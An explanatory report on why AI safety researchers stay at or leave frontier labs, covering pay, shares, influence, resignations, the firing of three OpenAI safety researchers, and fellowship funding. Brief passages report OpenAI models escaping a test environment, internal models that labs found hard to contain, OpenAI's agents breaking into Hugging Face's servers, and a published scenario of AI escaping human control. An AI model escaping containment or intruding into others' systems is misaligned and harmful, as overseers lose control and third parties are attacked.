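Computing power is the easiest of these to replace, because anyone with enough money can rent it. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a typical price in 2025, 64 GPUs running all year cost about $1.4 million. That is far more than a nonprofit pays a researcher, but a large donor could afford it. How much researchers lose by working outside a lab also depends on what they study. They can still study small models or AI policy, but can hardly continue designing training methods for the largest models.

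A lab job doesn't guarantee access to computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured. The team studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised computing power.

Outsiders can't rent unreleased models at any price. They can download open models, but these usually trail the labs' best by months. This matters most to researchers who study whether the strongest models deceive the people overseeing them, since weaker models may behave differently.

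People who leave also find out about the labs' plans later than their former colleagues do. Jacob Coxon told New York magazine that staying was a way to cope with feeling powerless, because an employee can at least watch the next model being trained and feel involved. But watching doesn't give an employee any say over the model. Inside information is useful to someone who can change a decision or is willing to blow the whistle. It may give others little more than comfort, because confidentiality agreements prevent them from sharing most of what they know.

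### Colleagues, status and interesting work

Coxon described Anthropic as a place where staff, who call themselves ants, write essays arguing with one another and willingly take duller, less prestigious jobs when the company needs them to. A close group like this is hard to leave, and its politeness may also make it easier to stay. Coxon said that if both sides are polite enough, one person can tell another that they are about to destroy the world, and both can then calmly end the video call.

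Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that one or two important hires can attract more, and that a major departure can lead to others. This suggests that researchers care whom they work with. But a rival that wants one member of a team often makes offers to the rest, so people who leave together may each be leaving for the money.

Status affects what people do before they join a lab. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed lab researchers off the record, told the podcast host Qureshi that "doomer", a word for people who fear disaster from AI, has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label. Sun thinks this mainly influences young people choosing between safety and capabilities work. Technical safety research carries less stigma, partly because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI's dangers. If that is right, a researcher would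 lose less status by moving to a safety team than by resigning to campaign for a slowdown.

A public resignation can bring attention, but nobody can rely on it. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. A very similar post in 2024 by Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team, drew 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing, since the American public had turned against data centres by the time Coxon resigned.

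Many researchers also enjoy the work. Coxon said the job felt at first like any other mathematical research, and that strategy seemed like something to leave to others. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #191* that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect its model Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. Someone who believes that would want to be there when it happens, regardless of salary.

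Sun also heard other motives, including optimism about what AI will do for humanity, a belief that AI is coming anyway, and fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass" once machines do most jobs. The last motive is financial, because a researcher who expects wages to collapse has an unusually strong reason to own shares in an AI company and may feel that no reasonable amount of savings is enough.

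### Believing that one's own lab is the safest

The Algorithmic Bridge divides lab staff into those who love the work and think AI will save everyone, and those who would rather be doing anything else but think AI will kill everyone without them. The reluctant ones usually believe that their own lab is more careful than the others.

Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and has since left. Wu told New York magazine that OpenAI justified itself by emphasising the benefits of AI, which required it to play down the most extreme risks. Anthropic, Wu said, emphasised the risks, which required it to see its competitors as villains. Coxon made a similar comparison in a resignation post quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), writing that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed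 that no one else would act responsibly.

One lab may well be more careful than the rest, but helping it build more powerful models makes the world safer only if it stays careful once it is ahead and its progress doesn't make its rivals hurry. A researcher could reasonably think Anthropic is the best of the frontier labs and still think its success speeds up a race that nobody should be running.

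According to Huxiu, the people New York magazine interviewed had known about the dangers all along, and some had joined because of them, but they came to trust the companies and the people running them less. Coxon decided to leave after discussing the coming year's plans with Anthropic's head of research. Some of those involved no longer expected governments to regulate AI in time, and thought international agreement even less likely.

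This suggests that trust in a lab keeps worried researchers there and that losing it makes them leave. But the magazine interviewed only people who had left. Others may have lost the same trust and stayed for their shares or their friends.

### Can a worried researcher do more good inside?

People who stay despite their fears often argue that they can influence the company. Researchers had some success at this in 2026. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Top researchers are scarce, so executives have a strong reason to listen to them.

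OpenAI attributes its policy positions to how fast its technology is advancing. Sources close to the companies also told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash and trying to shape rules they now saw as inevitable. OpenAI might therefore have moved in the same direction without pressure from staff. Brockman's cancelled donation is better evidence of staff influence than the bills are, because researchers had criticised the group that would have received it.

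Other attempts to change a lab from the inside failed. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gathered more than 250 employees behind a petition about the company's work with the Pentagon and sent its leaders a 25-page alternative. Google signed a deal that Turner considered too weak on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Turner resigned, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI's leaders listened carefully, agreed with everyone and then did nothing. Dissent can also be risky. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, an accusation they dispute.

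Researchers seem to have some influence from inside a lab, but it varies. They probably have the most when the company would struggle to replace them and has little to lose from the decision, such as when cancelling a donation rather than delaying a model. Their influence also depends partly on the possibility that they will leave, so a researcher who would never resign has less of it.

Resigning can also increase a researcher's influence. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very powerful AI, left in 2024 partly because the company increasingly restricted what its staff could publish. He also thought warnings about AI were easier to dismiss as hype when they came from industry (Fortune, 2024). Mary Phuong, who works at Google DeepMind, likewise invites people to be suspicious of what she says because a lab pays her.

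Phuong was one of 12 current and former lab staff whom the nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed for a video series, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Another, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, puts the risk of human extinction at 10% or more and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced it. This argument for doing safety research inside labs is strongest for work that outsiders can't do because it needs unreleased models.

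Some critics think such research does more harm than good. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that safety methods can't keep up with increasingly complex systems and also help companies turn their models into products. Studying dangerous abilities may give colleagues ideas for building them, and competition pushes labs towards commercial work whatever they first intended. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises people against joining any frontier lab because, it argues, the labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and none is on track to solve the hard safety problems.

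These objections apply more to some kinds of safety work than others. A technique that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it easier to sell, whereas a test that finds a model unfit for release could delay a product if managers act on the result. To judge whether the objections apply to them, researchers could ask whether their work has ever made the lab do something it didn't want to do.

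Researchers who stay also argue that someone less careful would replace them. One person who replied to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post urging lab staff to quit, made this argument despite putting the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50%. They argued that the replacement would probably be almost as good at capabilities research and care far less about the danger. In their view, humanity would be better off with the worried researcher still in the lab, where they might one day join many other staff in persuading their bosses to pause.

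This argument is plausible for an easily replaced engineer, but the labs' pay packages suggest that they consider their best researchers hard to replace. Every worried employee can also use the argument every year, and if all of them accept it, none of them leaves. Some might quit if enough people at rival labs quit too, because then no competitor would benefit, but each is waiting for the others.

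Kokotajlo uses the term "moral debt" for a broader version of this reasoning, which he heard repeatedly at OpenAI and from people at Anthropic. Its supporters plan to gain power and credibility first and then use them for good, for example by promoting sensible regulation. But they gain that power by helping to develop the technology they consider dangerous. The harm therefore comes before the good, and as long as competitors keep advancing, supporters have a reason to postpone the good again.

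Anthropic's defenders could reply that it has started to meet its obligation. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for labs to slow the pace at which they improve their models, and Sam Altman quickly agreed. The same call from a small company with no powerful models would have had far less effect. But Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need to act together, because any of them could stop on its own. Calling for a slowdown does little to meet Anthropic's obligation unless a lab then slows down.

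### Pay or mission?

If staff stay because they believe in a lab's mission, labs with a stronger reputation for safety should lose fewer people. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire published figures from career profiles that seem to fit this prediction. They give the share of new employees still at each company after two years. The last column converts that share into a yearly rate, assuming people are equally likely to leave in either year.

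| Company | Still there after two years | Implied departures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and almost eleven times more likely to move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse.

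These ratios are less impressive than they look. Anthropic was small and hiring quickly, and such companies usually take more people from larger rivals than they lose to them. Google DeepMind's retention was also almost as good as Anthropic's, even though DeepMind belongs to an advertising company. Both companies may just have been pleasant places to work.

The figures also predate the biggest pay offers. In the summer of 2025 Amodei said that many Anthropic employees had turned down Meta and that the company would not raise individual salaries to match Meta's offers. Employees who believed in Anthropic had financial as well as moral reasons to stay, though nobody could be sure how much its shares would rise. The shares were worth 4.7 times as much at the listing as at the end of 2025. An employee who had $5 million in unvested shares at the end of 2025, and turned down $20 million to keep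 them, would have had shares worth $23.5 million by November 2026.

Job moves in 2026 are harder to explain by mission. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and that several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI. Barret Zoph returned to OpenAI in January and by June was leaving it for the second time. People who move this often are probably not looking for the most responsible builder of AI, though some may want better computers or more say over what they build.

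Hayden Field, a reporter interviewed in The Verge's *Money no longer matters to AI's top talent*, argues that ideology and mission motivate researchers more than pay because most of them don't badly need more money. Another million dollars does matter less to someone who already has ten million, but rich people can still feel insecure, especially if they expect AI to take over their own jobs. A financial adviser told Axios that even clients with a great deal of equity often ask what would happen if their luck changed.

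Researchers' own explanations can't show whether something besides money keeps them in the labs, because Anthropic, the lab best known for its concern about safety, also reportedly pays the most. Amodei has worried privately that new hires are coming for the money. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* reports the mockery that followed and points out that nobody can test a person's convictions while the pay is so high. A recruit who cares only about safety and one who cares only about money would both choose Anthropic, and both would tell an interviewer that they believed in its mission.

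Suppose that half of a lab's recruits come mainly for the mission and half mainly for the money. If 95% of the first group and 80% of the second say they came for the mission, then 54% of the people who say so are telling the truth. Without asking, the lab's best guess would have been 50%, so it learns almost nothing from their answers.

Choices are better evidence of what motivates researchers when mission and money conflict. Coxon's resignation two months before any Anthropic shares vested is a clear example. Moves to Anthropic in its early years are somewhat better evidence than moves in 2026, because its shares were a much riskier bet then. Departures for universities or nonprofits would be better evidence still, but the SignalFire figures don't list them separately.

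People who switch labs may have different motives from people who leave AI altogether. A study of moves between labs could therefore find that money matters a great deal, even if interviews with people who left the industry found that it hardly matters.

### What lab staff thought in 2026

In July 2026 an open letter urged the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people who worked at frontier labs signed it, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders. The Next Web later reported more than 1,300 signatures. The letter followed an incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment.

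That is a remarkable number of people to criticise the direction of their own industry, but they are still a minority. Even if everyone who signed had worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, they would have been only about one in seven of the two companies' staff. The count may leave out people who agreed with the letter but were afraid to sign it. It may also include people who wanted only modest measures, and signing didn't commit anyone to leave.

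Coxon's resignation in September led more people to speak openly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said publicly that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10% and that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligent systems, though Hubinger considered the risk from present models low. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote of wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

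One Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat that Coxon was only saying publicly what they had all been saying. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times and based on interviews with a dozen employees of several labs, adds that some staff were urging executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards.

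On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases.

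If the labs kept their best models to themselves, safety researchers would have a stronger reason to stay, because outsiders might never get to study the most dangerous systems, though it would also give staff who think training itself should stop more reason to leave.

None of these reports shows how common such fears are. "Many" could mean 100 people or 2,000, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Palisade Research says its interviews aren't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and safety staff are overrepresented. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed a broader range of AI researchers in December 2024. The 1,489 who answered its question about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent harm gave a median probability of 10%. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, and most AI researchers don't work at frontier labs.

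People can evidently fear AI and still work on it. Hubinger stayed even though Hubinger's public estimate is about as alarming as anything in Coxon's resignation post. Asking lab staff only how dangerous they think AI is would therefore predict resignations poorly. A survey would also need to cover whether they trust their employer, whether they think they can change its decisions, and what they expect to be able to do outside the lab.

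## What happens to those who leave or say no?

People who left frontier labs because they were worried about AI have founded research groups, started newsletters, joined street protests and, in one case, studied poetry. Others have left one AI company and then started or joined another. The people in this table show how much the outcomes vary, but they are not a representative sample.

| Person | Job before leaving | Left | What came next | Money behind it |
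|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI governance, OpenAI | April 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project | Donations |
| Miles Brundage | Adviser on readiness for powerful AI, OpenAI | October 2024 | Founded AVERI, which promotes audits of AI companies | $7.5 million raised by January 2026 |
| Steven Adler | Safety researcher, OpenAI | Late 2024 | Independent research and a newsletter | Unclear |
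| Mrinank Sharma | Senior safety researcher, Anthropic | February 2026 | Planned to study poetry | Unclear |
| Jacob Coxon | Model training, Anthropic | September 2026 | Plans to work for a nonprofit | OpenAI shares, promised to charity |
| David Robinson | Transparency lead on the safety team, OpenAI | October 2026 | Essay in *The Atlantic*; next job unclear | Unclear |
| Mira Murati | Technology chief, OpenAI | September 2024 | Founded Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion from investors in 2025 |
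| Noam Shazeer | Co-leader of the Gemini models, Google | June 2026 | Joined OpenAI | New employer |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist, Google | August 2026 | Co-founded the startup Discovery Loop | Unclear |

In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might come to do AI research and escape human control. This kind of forecasting needs little computing power and no unreleased models, so a small group can do it on donations.

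Brundage took 15 months to launch AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. According to Fortune, AVERI was seeking $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year to cover all costs, including salaries and rent. That budget would allow pay close to METR's. AVERI had raised $7.5 million, which would last about 14 months at that rate. Murati's investors put in about 270 times as much. Some of AVERI's donors were current and former lab employees, so lab pay already funds a little of the work done outside the labs.

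Coxon's plans are less settled. In November he told AFP that he would ideally do safety research but thought there was not enough time left for it, and that only political action would slow the companies down. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he was speaking at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters the day after its share sale. Ten days earlier he had called his OpenAI shares "blood money" and said he was keeping them because he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. If he does, he will need a salary sooner than most researchers who leave with vested shares.

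### Counting the people nobody writes about

SignalFire's figures imply that about 18% of OpenAI's new employees leave each year. If that rate held for all of its roughly 4,000 staff, about 720 people would leave in a year, and even half that rate would mean 360. But only a few dozen leavers from all the labs ever make the news.

Reporters tend to write about people who are famous or who resign dramatically. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* grouped four departures from one week in February 2026 as "loud quitting" and linked them to ethical concerns. Sharma posted a two-page letter with footnotes, and Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced in the *New York Times* that she was resigning over advertising in ChatGPT. But the other two, both xAI co-founders, posted friendly goodbyes, which are weak evidence of an ethical objection.

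The Algorithmic Bridge argues that the news is biased the other way, because moves between labs make easy stories, while many people like Coxon leave the industry for good and nobody hears about them. That may be true, but the worried researchers it then lists, such as Evan Hubinger and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, all still worked at labs.

Failed attempts are the hardest to see. Someone who leaves a lab, spends eight months looking for a grant and then takes an ordinary software job will probably never announce it. If ten people try to start a research group and two succeed, only those two will appear in tables like the one above. The careers of Kokotajlo and Brundage are therefore a poor guide to the odds of succeeding after leaving a lab.

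Most of the available counts are incomplete. VietTimes' *Vì sao hàng loạt nhân tài công nghệ rời bỏ Google, Meta* cites an estimate that Meta has lost more than 200 prominent researchers. It also reports that more than 15 former key OpenAI staff held important posts at Anthropic by June 2026, seven of them from OpenAI's safety teams. The Meta estimate doesn't show where people went, and the OpenAI count leaves out anyone who didn't go to Anthropic. Akcigit and colleagues followed people wherever they went, but their data end in 2021 and put a nonprofit in the same category as Google.

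A better method is to trace everyone on a complete list. Eight Google researchers wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and all eight had left by 2023. Seven started companies and one joined OpenAI. Of the 42 founding staff of Thinking Machines Lab, 13 had left by May 2026, all for Meta, OpenAI or xAI. None of these 21 people went straight to a university or a research nonprofit.

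Both groups were unusually attractive to investors and rival labs, and safety researchers might behave differently. Anyone could check by looking up where the people named on a lab's 2023 safety papers work now. This would take a few weeks and be more informative than many more resignation letters.

### What leavers lose and gain

People who leave may have to give up several kinds of safety research that, according to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, benefit greatly from direct access to frontier models. One is testing whether a model has a specific dangerous ability and whether the safeguards against it work. Another is building "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. A third is finding ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Even interpretability, the study of what happens inside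 a model, increasingly needs a lot of computing power.

People who leave may also lose much of their productivity. According to OpenAI's figures, AI agents working for its median researcher do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. An independent researcher can use agents built on public models, but running them all day is expensive. Someone who left in 2023 gave up far less of this help than someone who leaves today.

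In return, leavers can say what they think and work on what they like. Robinson immediately argued in public that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this was no longer safe and the company should copy the backup systems and slow planning of nuclear power plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers. An employee could have made the same case internally, but OpenAI would not have had to respond publicly.

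Adler, too, can comment on the whole industry, and his experience at OpenAI was still useful after he left. About ten months later, in September 2025, he appeared on the podcast *Scaling Laws* to discuss how companies test their models and what regulators should know (Frazier and Adler, 2025).

Some inside knowledge goes out of date much faster than that. Knowing what an unreleased model can do is useful only until the company releases it, which may be within months. Coxon said in November that Anthropic planned to let its models start building their own successors as early as 2027, and that claim will soon be either confirmed or out of date. But knowing how a lab decides whether a model is safe enough, or who can overrule whom, may stay useful for years. Confidentiality agreements mostly cover the knowledge that expires soonest, so people who leave can more easily build a career on what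 they know that lasts longer.

Skills in training large models probably fade too, since methods change every year and few people outside a lab can keep practising. Someone who leaves a lab and spends three years on AI policy may know more about the labs' behaviour than when they left but be much less employable as an engineer.

### Can they go back?

The most sought-after researchers can easily return after leaving. Shazeer left Google in 2021 after it refused to release a chatbot he had helped build, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), and then co-founded Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring him back. He left for OpenAI less than two years later, shortly after telling a team that Google had cut its computing resources, Mint reports. But Shazeer had kept building AI models while he was away from Google, so he had no career gap to explain.

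Public criticism doesn't always prevent a return to a frontier lab either. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a post accusing it of neglecting safety, and joined Anthropic within two weeks. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a research nonprofit and later led safety work at a US government institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety and security committee. On his appointment, he warned that no company, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risks enough, according to the Israeli news site ynet.

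Coxon might return. He told an audience at Stanford that he was not sure he had been right to leave, and might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research. "Maybe I'll go back," he said, according to NDTV. It is unclear whether a lab would hire him. Leike joined a rival lab after criticising one, but Coxon has accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives.

Returning to a university can be hard, even with a job waiting. Professors who join labs often take academic leave, which keeps their post open. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on such leave in March 2026. But Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay in industry. He says that if he had such powerful research resources, he would find it very hard to return to graduate students with very little equipment,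 according to 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. This is one professor's forecast, but it fits the finding that about 70% of researchers who left universities were still in industry five years later.

If he is right, a guaranteed job is not enough to bring professors back, and universities would do better to offer them computing power. Gonzalez's ideal is a cycle in which academics learn something in industry and then teach it to students, so when professors don't come back, universities also lose what they would have taught.

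### People who say no

In September 2026, Bharat Chandar, a Stanford economist who studies AI and employment, and Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, publicly explained why they had stayed out of the labs. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) argue that AI expertise is gathering in a "Silicon Tower", which friends and colleagues from their universities have joined. They say that people inside become more productive and more powerful because they see the most advanced models first and learn to use them best. If professors and students keep leaving for the labs, they argue, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

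They worry mostly about who will be left outside the labs. A university that loses an expert on AI and jobs loses someone who can tell a legislature whether a company's claims about employment are true and who has no financial interest in the answer. Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three such experts, all leading economics professors, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports worries that corporate backing can distort how researchers approach this work and what solutions they propose.

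One objection to staying out is that an economist at Anthropic can study data about how people use its models that nobody at Stanford can see. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that Frazier warned at a panel that month of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to GPUs and tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) can do the research needed to hold labs accountable. Academics who refuse lab jobs keep their independence but may lack the access they need to study the labs. The case for staying out is therefore much stronger if governments or donors also pay for access.

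Chandar and Frazier's choice also differs from a machine-learning researcher's, because law and economics need less computing power. Among technical researchers, Yoshua Bengio is the best-known example of someone who stayed out. He remained at the University of Montreal when Hinton went to Google and Yann LeCun to Facebook in 2013. In 2025 he started LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI systems, with about $30 million from donors. But Bengio was already one of the most cited scientists in the world, and few people could raise that much. He had also co-founded an AI company in 2016, so he was not avoiding industry altogether.

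Less famous people who say no rarely explain why in public, and many never receive an offer to refuse. For example, a software engineer who takes the advice in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* and avoids every frontier lab never applies for a job at one.

Suppose 1,000 researchers could get a lab job if they tried. Of these, 700 never apply, and the other 300 all receive offers, which 60 turn down. In total, 760 stay out, but the lab knows about only the 60 who declined, or about 8%. Its 80% acceptance rate therefore makes it look more attractive to these researchers than it is.

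Public statistics don't show how many people turned down a lab either. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report*, 41% of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada went into industry in 2011 and 42% into academia. By 2022, 71% went into industry and 20% into academia. To find out how many of those who chose academia had turned down a lab, researchers would have to ask new PhDs which jobs they had considered, which they had applied for and which offers they had refused. Without the first question, they would miss most of the people who stay away on principle.

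### Three researchers whom OpenAI fired

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of an influential paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. All three had recently expressed alarm in public. Korbak had also written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

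Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge. He says the only reason he was given was the way he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. METR had been investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety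 researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter describes, but it did not say what that breach was. OpenAI also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith.

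Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against someone less critical. The company may have legal reasons for not publishing its evidence. But it could have given the researchers a written explanation, and its case looks weaker if Korbak is right that it didn't.

Uncertainty about the firings may affect the remaining colleagues more than the truth about them does. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Pamela Mishkin, a former employee, who thinks the firings will discourage dissent and undermine outside evaluation, because evaluators depend on staff who can talk to them freely. Suppose a researcher with $6 million in unvested shares sees a 0.5% chance each year of being fired for talking frankly with an auditor. The expected loss is $30,000 a year. If the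 firings raise that estimate to 5%, the expected loss rises to $300,000, although no rule has changed. A researcher on a work visa also risks having to leave the country.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described leaving and complaining as two ways to respond to an organisation that is getting worse. If complaining becomes more dangerous, some worried researchers will leave instead, and those with a lot to lose may keep quiet. Silence would be worse for everyone outside the lab, because a resignation at least draws attention to the problem.

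Dismissal doesn't have to end a career. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, after he had raised security concerns with its board. He published a widely read series of essays on AI and started an investment fund that was managing more than $1.5 billion by 2025. But his success as an investor doesn't help a researcher who wants to keep testing OpenAI's models.

The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside assessors within the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to protect open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with such groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, and in November it announced agreements with four assessors, including METR. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR, but so far it has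 not. Clear rules would help whichever account of the firings is correct, because employees need to know what they may share with an assessor before they share it.

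## What do fellowships for independent research offer?

Someone who leaves a lab, or never joins one, can apply for a fellowship, which pays a stipend for a fixed period of research, or for a grant, which has fewer conditions. The best-paid fellowships in AI safety pay as much per month as a professorship. But they last only a few months, and most are meant to bring newcomers into the field, so few would suit an experienced researcher who wants to leave a lab and keep working.

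### Who pays, and on what terms

Two frontier labs pay outsiders to do safety research. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors, and OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a substantial result by the end, such as a paper, dataset or benchmark (a standard test for AI models). They receive $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing, according to Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026).

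The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and pays the same stipend, according to the terms Anthropic (2026) advertised in July. Mentors propose projects, and fellows choose one and help shape it.

Nonprofits pay less. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, will pay $6,400 a month in its next programme, starting in January 2027, up from $5,000 in autumn 2026. It also covers housing, meals and travel. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that also provides workspace for OpenAI's and Anthropic's fellows, pays $8,400 a month through its *Astra Fellowship*. At MATS, fellows' freedom to choose their research depends on their mentor. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a cybersecurity benchmarks mentor who sets the direction of each project and a biosecurity mentor who lets fellows propose ideas the mentor has never considered.

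Grants leave more choices to the applicant. EA Funds, a charitable grant-maker, launched the Transformative AI Fund in 2026 to replace its Long-Term Future Fund. The Transformative AI Fund supports individuals and new organisations, typically with less than $150,000. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* pays for study, career changes and sabbaticals, and applicants propose their own budget.

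AI2050 funds both established and early-career academics. In November 2025 Schmidt Sciences (2025), a foundation created by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, named 28 scholars who could receive more than $18 million in total, an average of about $640,000 each. Early-career fellows in the 2024 group could each get up to $300,000 over two years, according to Schmidt Futures, a sister organisation.

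| Programme | Pay | Length | Computing budget | Who chooses the question | Who may publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | $3,850 a week | 21 weeks | Up to $15,000 a month | Fellow and mentor, within OpenAI's priorities | Fellow; OpenAI expects a paper, benchmark or dataset | OpenAI |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | $3,850 a week | 4 months, sometimes longer | About $15,000 a month | Fellow, from mentors' proposals | Fellow and mentors; Anthropic aims for a public result | Anthropic |
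| MATS, winter 2027 | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | 12 weeks; some fellows get 6–12 months more | Up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 for technical work | Depends on the mentor | Fellow and mentors | Mostly charitable donors |
| Constellation's Astra Fellowship | $8,400 a month | 5 months | About $15,000 a month for technical work | Fellow and mentor | Fellow and mentors | Constellation |
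| EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund | Typically under $150,000 in total | Varies | Part of the grant | Applicant | Applicant | Charitable donors |
| Coefficient Giving career transition grants | Applicant proposes a budget | Often 3–12 months | Part of the grant | Applicant | Applicant | Coefficient Giving |
| AI2050, early career (2024 terms) | Up to $300,000 for research | 2 years | Part of the grant | Researcher | Researcher | Schmidt Sciences |

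Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published a rule on whether it can delay or block a fellow's paper. Applicants who care about this should get the answer in writing before they start.

### How much of a salary does a stipend replace?

The next table compares each stipend with the $900,000-a-year lab package from the earlier example ($400,000 in salary and $500,000 in shares) and with a professor's salary of $170,000. It leaves out Coefficient Giving, which has no standard amount, and AI2050, which mainly funds research by people who already have a salary.

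| Programme | Total stipend | Yearly rate | Share of lab package | Share of lab salary alone | Share of professor's salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $80,850 | $200,200 | 22% | 50% | 118% |
| Anthropic | About $67,000 | $200,200 | 22% | 50% | 118% |
| Transformative AI Fund, if $150,000 is one person's pay for a year | $150,000 | $150,000 | 17% | 38% | 88% |
| Astra | $42,000 | $100,800 | 11% | 25% | 59% |
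| MATS, 12-month extension | $92,160 | $92,160 | 10% | 23% | 54% |
| MATS, 12 weeks | About $18,000 | $76,800 | 9% | 19% | 45% |

MATS fellows also get free housing and meals. If these are worth $4,000 a month in Berkeley, the yearly rate of their compensation rises to about $125,000, or 73% of the professor's salary.

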